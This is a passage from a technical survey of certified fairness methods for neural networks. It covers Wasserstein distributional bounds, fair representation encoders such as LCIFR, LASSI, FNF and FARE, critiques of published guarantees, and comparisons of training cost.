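This is the Lagrangian dual of the search over populations. If we take any population in the ball and subtract λsᵖ from the violation of everyone who has moved by s, each person's remaining violation is at most the maximum in the brackets. Because the population is in the ball, the average amount subtracted is at most λγᵖ, which the first term adds back. The argument does not require people to move as a whole. The bound is valid for every λ ≥ 0, though a poor choice of λ makes it looser.

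In the example with the jump, the expression in the brackets is largest either with no move, where it equals 0, or with a move of 1, where it equals 1 − λ. The bound is therefore 0.5λ + max(0, 1 − λ). It is smallest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.5, the true worst case. The result is the same for one, two or 1,000 applicants.

The calculation is easy because each applicant's maximum involves only one number, s, and B never decreases as s grows. We can evaluate B on a grid of distances and, for each grid step, combine the width at the far end with the penalty at the near end. This can only overstate the maximum, so the result is still a certificate. Beyond the last grid point, a width of 1 is always safe. In the example, grid steps of 0.1 give a bound of 0.556 and steps of 0.01 give 0.505. With 1,000 applicants and 500 distances, the method needs 500,000 interval passes, which is manageable for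 networks of this size. The same widths can be reused for every λ, and the bound is a convex function of λ, so finding the best λ is simple.

Yurochkin and Sun's bound for SenSeI has the same form but estimates the inner maximum by gradient search, so the bound can be too low.

### The published convergence check

Wicker and colleagues tested their optimiser on three census data sets and five kinds of training. For each combination, they took 50 people, computed B for 500 possible enlargements per person, and searched for the best assignment within the budget. They write that they enumerated every assignment, but that would mean more than 10⁷⁰ cases, so they presumably used a shortcut such as dynamic programming, which handles one person at a time.

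In six of the 15 comparisons, the optimiser's value was below this numerical optimum. The largest shortfall was 0.033, for a network trained with SenSR. The optimum was about 0.3 on average, and Wicker and colleagues regard errors of around 0.01 as acceptable. That tolerance is reasonable for an estimate, but the optimiser's value is not a proven upper bound, because it can be below the optimum.

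The other nine values were above the numerical optimum, by as much as 0.113. No assignment within the budget can give a value above the true maximum, so either the numerical search missed the maximum in these cases or the optimiser exceeded the budget. If the search missed it, the six low values may be further below the true maximum than they appear.

Recomputing the published distributional certificates with the dual bound would remove the doubt about them, because the dual bound needs no convergence check. Until someone does this, the certificates are best read as estimates of an upper bound. The estimates may well be accurate for networks whose bounds rise quickly and level off.

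### Two distances in one sum

The radius δ + s makes sense only if δ and s use the same units. In the formulas of Wicker and colleagues, δ is a fair distance, but the budget limits the plain length ‖v‖ of each move, so the triangle inequality no longer guarantees that the enlarged box contains the moved applicant.

The loan example shows how this can fail. With the published formulas, the box has half-widths of 0.6 times its radius for career break and 0.8 times for weekly hours. Suppose δ is 0.02 and an applicant's career break grows by 0.1 while everything else stays the same. The method enlarges the radius to 0.12 to cover this shift, but the box then allows the career break to change by only 0.072, so the shifted applicant falls outside it. Because the box is narrowest in the features that best predict gender, a certificate can fail to cover the shifts that matter most for fairness.

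The addition is safe if the fair distance of a move never exceeds its plain length, which requires every eigenvalue of S to be at least 1. The projection in SenSR's distance does not meet this requirement because its eigenvalues are 0 and 1.

There are two ways to repair the bound. The first is to move every side of the box outward by the full plain distance s, so that the half-width for feature i is δ√Sᵢᵢ + s. In the example, the half-widths become 0.112 for career break and 0.116 for weekly hours, and the box contains the moved applicant and the original method's entire box around them. This bound is looser but holds for any S. The second is to measure population shifts in the fair distance too. This makes the sum consistent but changes the meaning of γ, so a bank cannot set γ from ordinary Wasserstein distances between data sets.

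### Sampling error

A certificate computed on a sample describes the ball around that sample. To connect it to the real population, Wicker and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. Their Lemma 1 puts the error below τ with probability 1 − q if

n ≥ ln(2/q) / (2τ²).

They certify their networks on 1,000 people from the test set. At 95% confidence (q = 0.05), the sampling error could be as large as √(3.69 / 2,000), or about 0.043. That is about the size of the lowest distributional certificate in their main comparison, 0.042. Reducing the possible error to 0.01 would take about 18,400 people. With the 50 people in the convergence check, it would be 0.19.

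The lemma also has a gap. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent values, but the enlargements share a budget, so one applicant's value depends on everyone else's. The dual bound solves this problem too, because once λ is fixed, each applicant's term depends only on that applicant and lies between 0 and 1. If the bank chooses λ on separate data, it can add 0.039 to the dual bound for 1,000 people to obtain a certificate for the ball around the real population with 95% confidence. An error bound that accounts for how much the terms vary would often allow a smaller addition. For example, if their standard deviation is 0.05, an empirical Bernstein bound reduces the addition to about 0.013.

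One could instead make the ball large enough to contain the real population, but this would take far more data. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026), a general study of Wasserstein bounds, notes that the radius needed for N people with m features shrinks only at the rate N^(−1/m). With 14 features, as in the full Adult data set, halving the radius takes 2¹⁴ (16,384) times as many people.

### Newer Wasserstein certificates

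Most research on Wasserstein balls concerns prediction loss rather than fairness. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) calls the exact problem intractable for deep networks at an arbitrary radius and uses a relaxation. According to Wicker and colleagues, the resulting certificate depends on the network's global Lipschitz constant, which is hard to compute for large networks. The dual bound with intervals does not need this constant.

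Under the standard Lipschitz certificate, if the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, no population in the ball of radius γ can raise the average loss by more than Lγ. This bound can be loose because L is the loss's steepest slope anywhere. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loss with slope 1 near zero and slope ½ further out. For a single data point at 2, the certificate allows a rise of γ, but the worst population raises the loss by only γ/2.

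Le and colleagues compute L more precisely for ReLU networks by taking the steepest slope over all on-off patterns of the neurons that actually occur. They also construct a bad population by moving a small part of one data point's weight very far away. The upper and lower bounds are equal if the pattern stays the same however far one moves in the steepest direction. This result does not extend to fairness, because prediction loss can grow without limit but a violation cannot exceed 1, so moving a data point very far uses up the budget for little gain.

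A Lipschitz constant can give a bound more directly. If the score changes by at most L per unit of fair distance, no violation can exceed Lδ in any population. For the network that scores people by income, this bound is 0.004, which is exact, while the enlarged boxes give 0.048. For wide networks, easily computed constants tend to be loose, but a bank can calculate both bounds and use the smaller one.

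Another approach uses the slope of the loss at the data to predict the effect of a small shift. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* develops this approach for attacks on image classifiers. Chu points out that the prediction is accurate only as the allowed shift approaches zero and is not a true upper bound.

Chu proposes a certificate that needs neither a slope nor a Lipschitz constant. For each distance t, it uses the largest rise in loss that any data point can reach within that distance. The bound is the height, at the budget, of the lowest concave curve above those values. The curve is concave to account for shifts that move only part of the data, since moving half the weight to distance 1 contributes half the curve's height at 1.

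The table shows each method's result at γ = 0.5 for the ramp that is 0 up to a distance of 0.9 and reaches 1 at a distance of 1. In the last column, only one of ten applicants has this ramp, and the others always have a violation of 0.

| Method | Always an upper bound? | One applicant | Ten applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| True worst case | – | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Best assignment of whole moves | No | 0 | 0.1 |
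| Slope at the data | No | 0 | 0 |
| Lagrangian dual | Yes | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chu's concave curve | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lipschitz certificate, capped at 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The concave curve is too high for ten applicants because it treats all of them like the worst one. The dual uses a separate curve for each applicant.

Computing Chu's curve exactly is often intractable for a deep network, so Chu also gives a looser version that works layer by layer. It beat the Lipschitz certificate on a small network that predicts travel times in Madrid using tanh, an activation that levels off. For ReLU layers the two methods give the same result, so a typical fairness network would benefit from Chu's version only at its final softmax.

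Le and colleagues show how much the choice of moves can matter by attacking an image classifier that was right on 93.7% of a set of small photographs. When no image could move further than the budget, accuracy fell to 73.7%. When the budget limited the average move instead, with p = 2, an earlier attack that moves whole images lowered accuracy to 58.7%. Their own attack, which spends the budget on the easiest images first and can move part of an image's weight, lowered it to 46.5% with p = 2 and 32.9% with p = 1. L-DIF moves whole applicants by gradient steps, so it may be missing worse populations in the same way.

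## Guarantees built into the representation or the update rule

The methods so far compute a bound on a whole network, and most penalise that bound during training. A proof can also cover only one part of the system. For example, a credit bureau could convert each applicant's record into a short list of numbers, called a representation, and give banks only that list. If the conversion provably shrinks or hides the differences that should not count, each bank can train its own network on the result. Zhang and Sun instead start from a fair network and change how it learns, so that no update should make it unfair.

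### Keeping similar people close together

LCIFR, the method in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020), trains an encoder that gives similar people similar representations. A regulator defines similarity with a logical rule. For example, two people might count as similar if they agree in every categorical feature except race and differ by at most 0.3 standard deviations in each numerical feature (for age, about four years in the Adult data).

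During training, a gradient search looks for a similar person whose representation is too far from that of x, and the encoder learns to bring the two closer. A helper classifier keeps the representation useful for prediction. After training, an exact solver computes the largest remaining distance for each person,

r(x) = max over similar x′ and all j of |fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x′)|,

where fⱼ is the j-th number in the representation. The bank receives f(x) and r(x). If it can prove that its classifier makes the same decision everywhere within r(x) of f(x), everyone similar to x gets the same decision as x. This proof involves no probability, but it is local, so the bank must repeat it for every applicant.

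The bank doesn't need to know the similarity rule, but the guarantee doesn't extend to its classifier without a further check. That check is easy for a classifier that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. If the weights are 2 and −1 and r(x) is 0.1, the sum can change by at most 0.3, so the certificate holds for anyone whose sum is more than 0.3 from the threshold. A more complicated classifier can turn a tiny difference into opposite decisions. On Health, a data set of medical insurance claims, Ruoss and colleagues could certify only 34% of people for a classifier with two hidden layers. Training that classifier to withstand small changes raised the share to 70.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

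The table shows the main results for a rule that allows small differences in numerical features and any difference in certain categorical features, such as gender or race. Crime is a data set of US communities. "One decision" is the accuracy of giving everyone the more common outcome.

| Data set | One decision | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, LCIFR | Certified, ordinary | Certified, LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
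| Adult | 75.4% | 83.3% | 81.3% | 47.5% | 97.6% |
| Compas | 55.6% | 65.6% | 63.7% | 30.9% | 75.6% |
| Crime | 50.4% | 84.4% | 81.5% | 6.2% | 63.3% |
| German | 71.0% | 76.0% | 70.0% | 68.0% | 95.5% |
| Health | 68.0% | 80.7% | 80.7% | 24.7% | 97.3% |
| Law School | 73.7% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 11.6% | 28.9% |

The Health result is impressive because accuracy did not fall. The German result is nearly worthless because balanced accuracy was 49.8%, no better than chance, so the high certified share probably comes from giving almost everyone the same decision. On Law School, Ruoss and colleagues gave fairness a hundredth of the weight they gave it on Adult, which helps explain the low certified share.

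They also reused one Health encoder for five medical predictions it had not been trained for. The task with the highest balanced accuracy (70.8%) had the lowest certified share (86.1%), the task with the lowest balanced accuracy (56.0%) had the highest certified share (98.4%), and the other three followed the same reverse order. A classifier that distinguishes less between people is easier to certify, so a certified share means little without the balanced accuracy.

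The main encoders had at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons. For an encoder with 200 hidden neurons, the exact solver certified 92.6% of people in the Adult data under a rule that allowed only small numerical differences. A faster approximation certified 91.4%.

### Certificates for photographs

Neither part of LCIFR works for photographs. Comparing pixels does not show whether two faces differ only in skin tone, and the solver cannot handle networks large enough to process images. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) addressed both problems with a method called LASSI.

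They define similarity with Glow, a generative network that converts an image into a code and can convert the code back into exactly the same image. The average code of people labelled as pale, minus the average code of everyone else, gives a direction a. If z is the code of a photograph, the similar people are the images with codes

z + t · a, for t between −1 and 1.

Training brings their representations together by sampling points on this line. To certify the result, LASSI uses random sampling instead of a solver.

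1. It adds random multiples of a to z, computes the representation each time, and finds the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the results. Neighbouring points on the line share most of their noise, so their centres cannot be far apart. The samples provide an upper bound on that distance.
2. It adds random noise to the centre and lets the classifier vote. If the winning decision gets at least a share p of the votes, it cannot change within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and p = 0.99, this radius is 2.33.

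The certificate holds if the radius in step 2 exceeds the distance in step 1. Either step can fail because of an unlucky sample, but if each fails with probability at most 0.001, the certificate is correct with probability at least 99.8%. The certificate covers the combined system, including the sampling, so a deployed version must sample too. Certifying one image took up to six seconds.

Sampling uses only a network's outputs, so it works on networks of any size. The encoder in the main experiments had about 28 million weights, far more than exact solvers can handle, and Glow added more. The table shows the share of 312 celebrity photographs that were certified when the task was to recognise a smile. "Augmented" training adds similar images generated by Glow. In the last three columns, the direction a is perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier for the attribute. Accuracy was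 between 85% and 87% throughout.

| Attribute | Average: ordinary | Average: augmented | Average: LASSI | Boundary: ordinary | Boundary: augmented | Boundary: LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 0.6% | 12.2% | 98.0% | 34.0% | 90.3% | 98.8% |
| Young | 38.2% | 43.0% | 98.8% | 73.1% | 90.3% | 97.9% |
| Heavy make-up | 0.4% | 13.7% | 91.3% | 11.5% | 87.4% | 98.8% |
| Pale, young and blond | 0.0% | 3.6% | 86.5% | 23.7% | 82.2% | 98.7% |

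LASSI's advantage over augmented training is very large with the first definition and modest with the second, possibly because a difference of averages also picks up traits that are only correlated with the attribute. The two lines also differ in length, so the comparison is not exact. On FairFace, a data set balanced by race, LASSI raised the certified share for predicting one of nine age groups from 0% to 65.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

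The certificate's usefulness depends on how well Glow generates variations of a face. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that the line in Glow's latent space may leave out images that a person would consider similar. If Glow renders darker skin badly, the certificate covers distorted faces instead of the people it should protect.

### A limit on every later classifier

Encoders for group fairness can give a stronger kind of guarantee, because it covers every classifier that a bank might train, including one designed to discriminate. The reason is that any approval rule can double as a guess about gender. Suppose a bank approves 60% of women and 40% of men. Guessing "woman" for everyone it approves and "man" for everyone else is right for 60% of each group, a balanced accuracy of 60%. In general,

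parity gap = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1,

with the guesses reversed if the bank favours men. If nobody can guess gender from the representation with more than 60% balanced accuracy, no classifier trained on it can have a gap above 0.2.

The best possible guesser is hard to find. Adversarial debiasing trains a guesser, but it may be weak. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) tested an adversarial method called MaxEnt-ARL on the Adult data. The adversary used in training was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. After some simple preprocessing, another adversary was right 85.18% of the time, which is enough to produce a parity gap of 0.70.

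### Fair Normalizing Flows

Balunović and colleagues build their encoder from two invertible networks, one for each gender, so that they can write down the best guesser. Because each network is invertible, a standard formula converts the probability density of women's records into the density of their representations, and likewise for men. The best guesser picks the gender with the higher density at each point, and its accuracy is easy to estimate by sampling. With about 3,500 samples from each group, the estimated limit on the gap is at most 0.05 too low with 95% confidence.

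Training makes the two densities as similar as possible while keeping the representation useful. For purely categorical data, the fairest invertible encoder needs no training. It gives the most common type of record among women the same representation as the most common type among men, then matches the second most common types, and so on. This can pair people who repay loans with people who don't, so Balunović and colleagues also use a version that matches only records with the same predicted outcome.

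On the Adult data, their limit on an adversary's balanced accuracy was 61.12%, which limits the parity gap to 0.22. An adversary they trained reached 59.56%, so the limit was fairly tight. The classifier's accuracy was 84.43%, compared with 86.09% for LAFTR. On Health, the measured gap fell from 0.39 to 0.08 and accuracy fell by 3.9%. On Crime, limiting the gap to 0.23 reduced accuracy more, from 85% to 69%.

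The guarantee is exact only if the densities of the original records are known, and in practice a bureau must estimate them. If each estimate is off by less than 0.05 in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any event), the true limit may be up to 0.1 higher than the calculated one. Usually nobody can compute that error. Balunović and colleagues suggest that regulators could set rules for estimating the densities.

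The encoder also needs each applicant's gender as an input. A man and a woman with otherwise identical records go through different networks, so they may get different representations and opposite decisions. As with separate approval thresholds, achieving group fairness this way reduces individual fairness.

### Why a small set of representations helps

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, avoid density estimation by allowing only a limited number of representations. Their encoder sorts everyone into k cells, and all people in a cell get the same representation. A classifier can then only approve or reject whole cells. If cell i contains a share pᵢ of all women and qᵢ of all men, the largest possible gap is

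max(p₁, q₁) + … + max(pₖ, qₖ) − 1.

For example, if three cells contain 50%, 30% and 20% of women, and 30%, 30% and 40% of men, the limit is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. A bank reaches this limit by approving only the applicants in the first cell.

These shares are proportions, so a bureau can estimate them by counting and put a confidence interval around each one without assuming anything about the shape of the data. With continuous representations, hardly any two people have the same one, so a sample gives little information about the balance of men and women at any point.

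1. Use the training data to bound the overall shares of women and men.
2. Use held-out data to bound the share of each gender within every cell.
3. Use a third set of data to bound the average over cells, weighted by how common each cell is.

The error probabilities allowed in the three steps add up to 5%, so the upper bound holds with at least 95% confidence for the population the data came from.

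Using more cells preserves more information about applicants but leaves fewer people in each cell, which loosens the certificate. Suppose there are 100 cells, each containing equal numbers of men and women, so the true limit is zero. The certificate is about 0.11 with 1,000 held-out people per cell and about 0.34 with 100.

FARE creates the cells with a decision tree, which chooses splits so that people in a cell tend to have the same outcome but are mixed in gender. The part with the guarantee is therefore the tree rather than a neural network, although a bank can train a neural network on the tree's output. Six cells were enough to predict income across the United States with an accuracy of 75.1% and a measured gender gap of 0.005.

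On the Health dataset, where the protected attribute was being over 60, a classifier trained on one encoder's output had an accuracy of 79.3% and a measured gap of 0.262, below the certified upper bound of 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on the same encoder's output, half of them to discriminate as much as possible, and none had a gap above the bound.

The certificates were much looser when encoders were reused for other medical predictions. For one task, the measured gap was at most 0.05, but the certified bound was 0.57. For three others, the bound was tighter, at 0.12, but accuracy was only one or two percentage points higher than making the same decision for everyone would achieve on the test data of Ruoss and colleagues.

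### Newer encoders and pretrained models

FARE's users cannot choose the certificate in advance. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, which lets the user set the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. FRG trains an encoder and an adversary on most of the data, then measures the adversary's gap on the rest. If the upper confidence limit on that gap exceeds the user's maximum, FRG returns "No Solution Found".

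In tests on three data sets, FRG kept the gap within the chosen limit in at least 90% of runs, as intended. FARE did too, but the bounds it certified were often several times larger than the limit. But Luo and colleagues used 20 runs per setting, and even 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%.

More seriously, FRG's result is not a proven upper bound, because the proof assumes the best possible adversary and FRG trains an ordinary one. If the trained adversary has a balanced accuracy of 52% but a better one could reach 65%, FRG measures a gap of 0.04 when a bank could create one of 0.30. Luo and colleagues considered bounds that avoid this assumption but found them too loose to be practical.

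*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) solves the adversary problem by limiting its guarantee to logistic classifiers, for which the best adversary can be computed because the training problem is convex. The guarantee does not cover a neural network trained on the representation.

Work on pretrained models relies mostly on measurement. *FairNVT* (2026) adds noise to the part of a pretrained transformer's representation that carries the protected attribute, and reports that this makes the attribute harder to predict on image and text data. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a pretrained model that produces fair representations of a new table in a single pass, without further training. On census data from Alabama, its trade-offs between fairness and accuracy were competitive with those of older methods. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025),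 which trains a small encoder on frozen features from a larger model, does provide theoretical guarantees about training, recovering the representation and reusing it. LASSI's sampling could in principle also certify a pretrained encoder, given a definition of similar inputs.

### Starting fair and trying to stay fair

Zhang and Sun aim for global fairness between people who differ only in sensitive attributes. Their network keeps those attributes, although deleting them would achieve this immediately. For a binary attribute such as gender, each update uses a person's recorded value with probability e^γ / (e^γ + 1) and the opposite value otherwise, so the two are equally likely when γ = 0.

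Lemma 3.1 shows that a fair starting network exists, because a network with all its weights at zero treats everyone alike. Such a network can hardly learn, so Zhang and Sun start with tiny random weights instead and check the networks with Fairify. It proved all six starting networks fair. On four of the six data sets, the starting accuracy matches the "one decision" figure from Ruoss and colleagues' test data, so those four networks probably gave everyone the same decision.

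Equal decisions do not imply equal scores, though. A network that gives every woman 0.501 and every man 0.502 approves everyone and passes Fairify's check, but its scores depend on gender. The later lemmas require equal scores.

The output is fair if no neuron in the layer before it responds to gender (Lemma 3.2). Training can change those neurons, so Lemma 3.3 gives two conditions for an update to preserve fairness. For each weight, the slope of the output with respect to that weight must either be the same for both genders or add up to zero across them.

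The proof for equal slopes treats the network as linear near its current weights. A small network shows what can go wrong. Let x lie between 0 and 1, let s be 1 for women and −1 for men, and let

f = qx + max(0, qx + s − 3).

At q = 1.9, the second term is zero for everyone, so men and women have equal scores and slopes. If an update raises q to 2.1, a woman with x = 1 scores 2.2 and an otherwise identical man scores 2.1. An approval threshold of 2.15 then approves the woman and rejects the man. Smaller steps only delay the problem until q passes 2. Randomising gender does not prevent it either, because gender has no effect on the update.

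Requiring the slopes to add up to zero fails for a different reason. In the model f = vx + ws, with v and w starting at zero, the slope for w is 1 for women and −1 for men, which adds up to zero. But gradient descent multiplies each person's slope by their prediction error. If the women in a batch repaid and the men did not, both groups' contributions increase w, and f depends on gender after one update.

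Coin flips help with this because they make the expected push on w zero whatever the outcomes, so the average over many training runs is fair. But a bank deploys only one network, and the pushes in an actual batch rarely cancel. With a batch of 64, as in Zhang and Sun's experiments, and a starting score of 0.5 for everyone, w stays at exactly zero only if 32 pushes go each way, which happens about 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, men and women get slightly different scores after the first update.

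Under Theorem 3.4, the network is therefore only "expected" to be fair after one update. The theorem requires a value of γ for which the randomised slopes average to zero. If a weight's slope is a for the recorded gender and b for the other, this means e^γ · a + b = 0. For w, the only solution is γ = 0, which makes the randomisation a coin flip. For a constant term added to a neuron's sum, a and b are both 1, so the equation has no solution. The condition makes sense only if it exempts weights whose slopes are equal for both genders. With that exemption, the network in the example with q meets the condition but still becomes unfair.

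Zhang and Sun bound the random part with Chebyshev's inequality. For a standard deviation of σ and n samples, the probability that a change exceeds τ is at most σ²/(nτ²). More samples make large changes unlikely, but strict fairness allows no difference, and at τ = 0 the inequality gives no bound. The errors can also accumulate over the roughly 40,000 updates in 100 passes through the Adult data.

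Proposition 3.5 states that the trained network is "guaranteed" to be fair for every possible input. The proposition has no separate proof, and the earlier results do not support it because they hold only approximately and in expectation.

The method may still work well in practice. A randomised gender column doesn't help prediction, and using it adds noise to the scores, so training tends to push weights such as w back towards zero. When Zhang and Sun changed the sensitive attribute of each person in their test data, no decision changed in any of nine comparisons. But they ran the verifier only on the starting networks, so the global claim is untested for the trained ones.

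Running Fairify or FairQuant on the trained networks would test it directly. A bank could also get the guarantee without a verifier by entering the same gender for every applicant when it uses the network. People who differ only in gender would then get identical scores, and if the network was trained with coin flips, accuracy should barely drop.

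## Training time and network size compared

Published training times for certified methods range from two minutes to almost twelve hours, but they come from different machines, networks and training schedules. Most papers compare the training times of certified methods with each other rather than with those of heuristics. In the table, figures marked "estimate" come from counting passes through the network, and the rest come from measured times.

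| Method | Network timed | Hardware | Training time | Cost relative to ordinary training | Largest network trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP | 8 to 100 neurons | 2080Ti GPU, 20-core processor | 9 minutes to 11.8 hours | 90 to 1,420 times | 100 neurons |
| SenSR | 8 to 64 neurons | 2080Ti GPU, 20-core processor | 3 to 22 seconds | 11 times or more per update (estimate) | 2,000 neurons |
| F-IBP | Over 4,000 neurons | Laptop | Under 5 minutes | 3 times per update (estimate) | Over 4,000 neurons |
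| L-DIF | 4,096 neurons | Laptop | Under 1 hour | 120 times per update with 10 × 10 search steps (estimate) | 4,096 neurons |
| LCIFR | 124 neurons | T4 GPU | 497 seconds | 4.2 times | 200 neurons |
| Fair start with randomised gender | 124 neurons | T4 GPU | 122 seconds | 1.02 times | 6,148 neurons |

The times in the first two rows come from Benussi and colleagues, and those for F-IBP and L-DIF come from Wicker and colleagues. The times in the last two rows come from Zhang and Sun, who developed the method in the last row.

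### Where the solver's time goes

Benussi and colleagues report an average training time of about three hours, but times varied widely between data sets. Training averaged about 14 minutes on Crime, 15 minutes on German credit, 3.7 hours on Adult and 8.1 hours on Credit, a data set of payment defaults with 144 features. The longest run was 11.8 hours, for a network with two layers of 16 neurons on Credit. A network with a single layer of 64 neurons took 10.5 hours on the same data.

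At these small sizes, training time grew much more slowly than the exponential worst case. On Adult, it rose from 121 minutes with 8 neurons in one layer to 302 minutes with 64, and a network with 100 neurons took nine hours. Adding depth increased training time more than adding width, with 32 neurons in two layers taking 353 minutes. One likely reason is that the second layer's inputs have wider ranges, so the solver can settle fewer of that layer's neurons in advance.

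Wicker and colleagues stress that their laptop was faster than a machine with several GPUs. But Benussi and colleagues list only one GPU, and a MILP solver runs mostly on the CPU. Benussi and colleagues also solved the problems in each batch one after another, and expect solving them in parallel to save a lot of time.

F-IBP is still far faster than the solver. It trained networks of more than 4,000 neurons in under five minutes, while the solver needed over ten hours for a network of 64 neurons. Part of this speed-up comes from using a looser bound.

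### Measured times for SenSR

In the same experiments, SenSR, a heuristic, took between 3 and 22 seconds, and the solver-based method took between 180 and about 4,700 times as long. Both methods used the same learning rates and number of epochs, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

The comparison with ordinary training is much less informative. Training without the sensitive columns took 21 seconds on Adult for the smallest network, and SenSR took 17. On Credit, the times were 28 and 7 seconds. SenSR does more work per update, so it must have made fewer updates to finish sooner.

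The explanation is probably that an "epoch" here is a single batch, not the usual full pass through the training data. In the original SenSR code, which Benussi and colleagues adapted, an epoch is one batch, and their solver times on Adult also suggest this. With about 36,000 training records, 200 full passes would require over seven million solver runs. Since the smallest network trained in two hours, the solver would have had to finish 1,000 problems a second.

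If each epoch was a batch, SenSR trained for only 400 batches on Adult, whereas Yurochkin and colleagues used 12,000. At the measured speed, 12,000 batches would take roughly ten minutes, about twice the upper limit for F-IBP, which trained a far larger network. The two schedules differ too much to show which method is faster, but they do show that SenSR normally takes more than a few seconds to train.

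### When a certificate is cheaper than a search

On the same network, a SenSR update with K search steps takes K + 1 pairs of forward and backward passes, while an F-IBP update takes about three. The two methods therefore need about the same computation at K = 2, and F-IBP needs less when K is larger. SenSR's search steps can skip the gradients for the network's weights, which cuts the computation in those steps by roughly a third and raises the break-even point to about K = 3.

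Published searches are much longer than that. For Adult, Yurochkin and colleagues used 40 steps, after a preliminary search along the sensitive directions. Each update therefore took more than 41 pairs of passes, about 14 times as many as F-IBP needs.

The result reverses in other comparisons. Deleting the gender column adds no passes, and a group penalty adds almost no computation to an ordinary update, so both take less computation than F-IBP. L-DIF, however, runs one search inside another. With 10 steps in each, moving the applicants takes 10 × 11 = 110 pairs of passes, and the final attack and the update bring the total to about 120. That is 40 times as many as F-IBP and 11 times as many as SenSR with a 10-step search.

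U-DIF should fall in between, because each step of its search needs only an interval pass and its gradient. With ten steps, an update would take somewhat over 20 pairs. Wicker and colleagues don't report a separate training time for U-DIF, but they call L-DIF their most demanding method.

Group fairness heuristics differ just as widely in running time. Cruz and Hardt timed them on gradient-boosted trees, a common alternative to neural networks for tabular data. Adjusting the thresholds of a trained model added little to the training time, since the linear program involved usually took a few seconds to solve. Exponentiated gradient and grid search, which train many models in turn, took 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training. How long certified training takes therefore depends on both the certificate and the heuristic.

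The number of passes predicts training time well only for networks large enough to keep the hardware busy. Zhang and Sun made about 40,000 updates in 122 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds each. Their network has only a few thousand weights, so the arithmetic takes a tiny fraction of that time, and the rest is spent loading data and starting operations on the GPU. Tripling the arithmetic on such a network might not triple the training time.

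### Time spent checking the network

The 2% overhead that Zhang and Sun report covers only the updates. Their method also requires a proof that the starting network is fair, which took Fairify 38.1 minutes for Adult and between 2.3 and 14.9 minutes for each of the other five data sets. With this check, the total time for Adult is about 20 times that of ordinary training and almost five times LCIFR's 497 seconds. LCIFR's figure is also incomplete, because it excludes the time needed to compute certificates after training.

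A bank could verify one starting network and reuse it for many training runs without repeating the check. But the trained network makes the decisions, and checking it can take far longer. Zhang and Sun mention an accurate Adult classifier for which Fairify processed only 21 of 16,000 partitions in 178 minutes, finding 15 unfair and leaving six undecided. At that rate, the whole check would take about three months.

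They also trained a network with 8.4 million parameters, the largest in the table, but report only its accuracy, not its training time. The randomisation itself should still take little computation, because changing a gender value takes the same effort whatever the size of the network, whereas verification takes more as the network grows.

### The size one can train and the size one can certify

Benussi and colleagues certified networks with two layers of 2,048 neurons, but the largest network they trained with the solver had 100 neurons. The larger networks had about 4.4 million weights, compared with 4,200 in the smaller one. They trained the larger networks in the ordinary way, without the sensitive columns, and used the solver only afterwards to certify them.

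Certifying a network takes one solver run, but training takes one for every person in every batch. At three minutes per run, the time limit for the large networks, a batch of 100 people would take five hours. The training problems are easier because one person is fixed in each, but the solver must still be fast enough to handle many thousands of them.

Certifying a large network is also of little use if the bound is close to 1. Benussi and colleagues describe their bounds as informative for thousands of neurons in one place and for hundreds in another. The lower figure fits better with their finding that the certified values rose with network size.

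Neuron counts are a rough measure of network size. With Adult's 40 input features, a network with 4,096 neurons in one layer has about 170,000 weights, but one with the same number split equally between two layers has about 4.3 million. Wicker and colleagues compare their times with those of single-layer networks, although their standard network has two layers. Two networks with "more than 4,000 neurons" could therefore differ by a factor of 25 in their number of weights.

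It is unclear how much a bank would gain from a larger network on data like Adult. Zhang and Sun tried networks ranging from one layer of 16 neurons to nine layers with up to 256 neurons each, and accuracy changed by little more than one percentage point. The limits on network size matter more for images and text.

### How the bound loosens with width

Fast training on wide networks is useful only if the resulting certificate stays small. The distributional certificates of Wicker and colleagues rose steadily with network size, as the theory of interval bounds predicts. In a linear network with random weights, tightness is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so going from 256 to 4,096 neurons makes the bound four times looser. If the network treated people exactly as before, a certificate of 0.05 would become 0.20.

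Training against the bound should reduce this effect. The effect may still be greater for the distributional certificate than for the local one, because the distributional certificate uses larger boxes. In a larger box, more ReLU neurons can be either on or off, and each of them adds error.

The bound may also rise partly because wider networks are less fair. Plotting the attack lower bound next to the certificate at each width could help separate this effect from the effect of the approximation. If only the certificate rises, the approximation is probably responsible, though a weak attack could produce the same pattern. Wicker and colleagues compared the two bounds only across values of γ, not across widths.

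Depth is a bigger problem than width because the bounds become exponentially less tight as networks get deeper. According to *CTBENCH*, some researchers now propose making networks wider instead of deeper. The two-layer networks used in fairness research avoid most of this problem.

### Certified training on images

Robustness researchers have applied interval training to inputs much larger than a row of tabular data. The largest data set in *CTBENCH* is TinyImageNet, which contains small photographs of 200 kinds of object. Each image has 12,288 inputs, about 300 times as many as Adult. All the networks in the main comparison share a seven-layer convolutional design, which is small by current standards.

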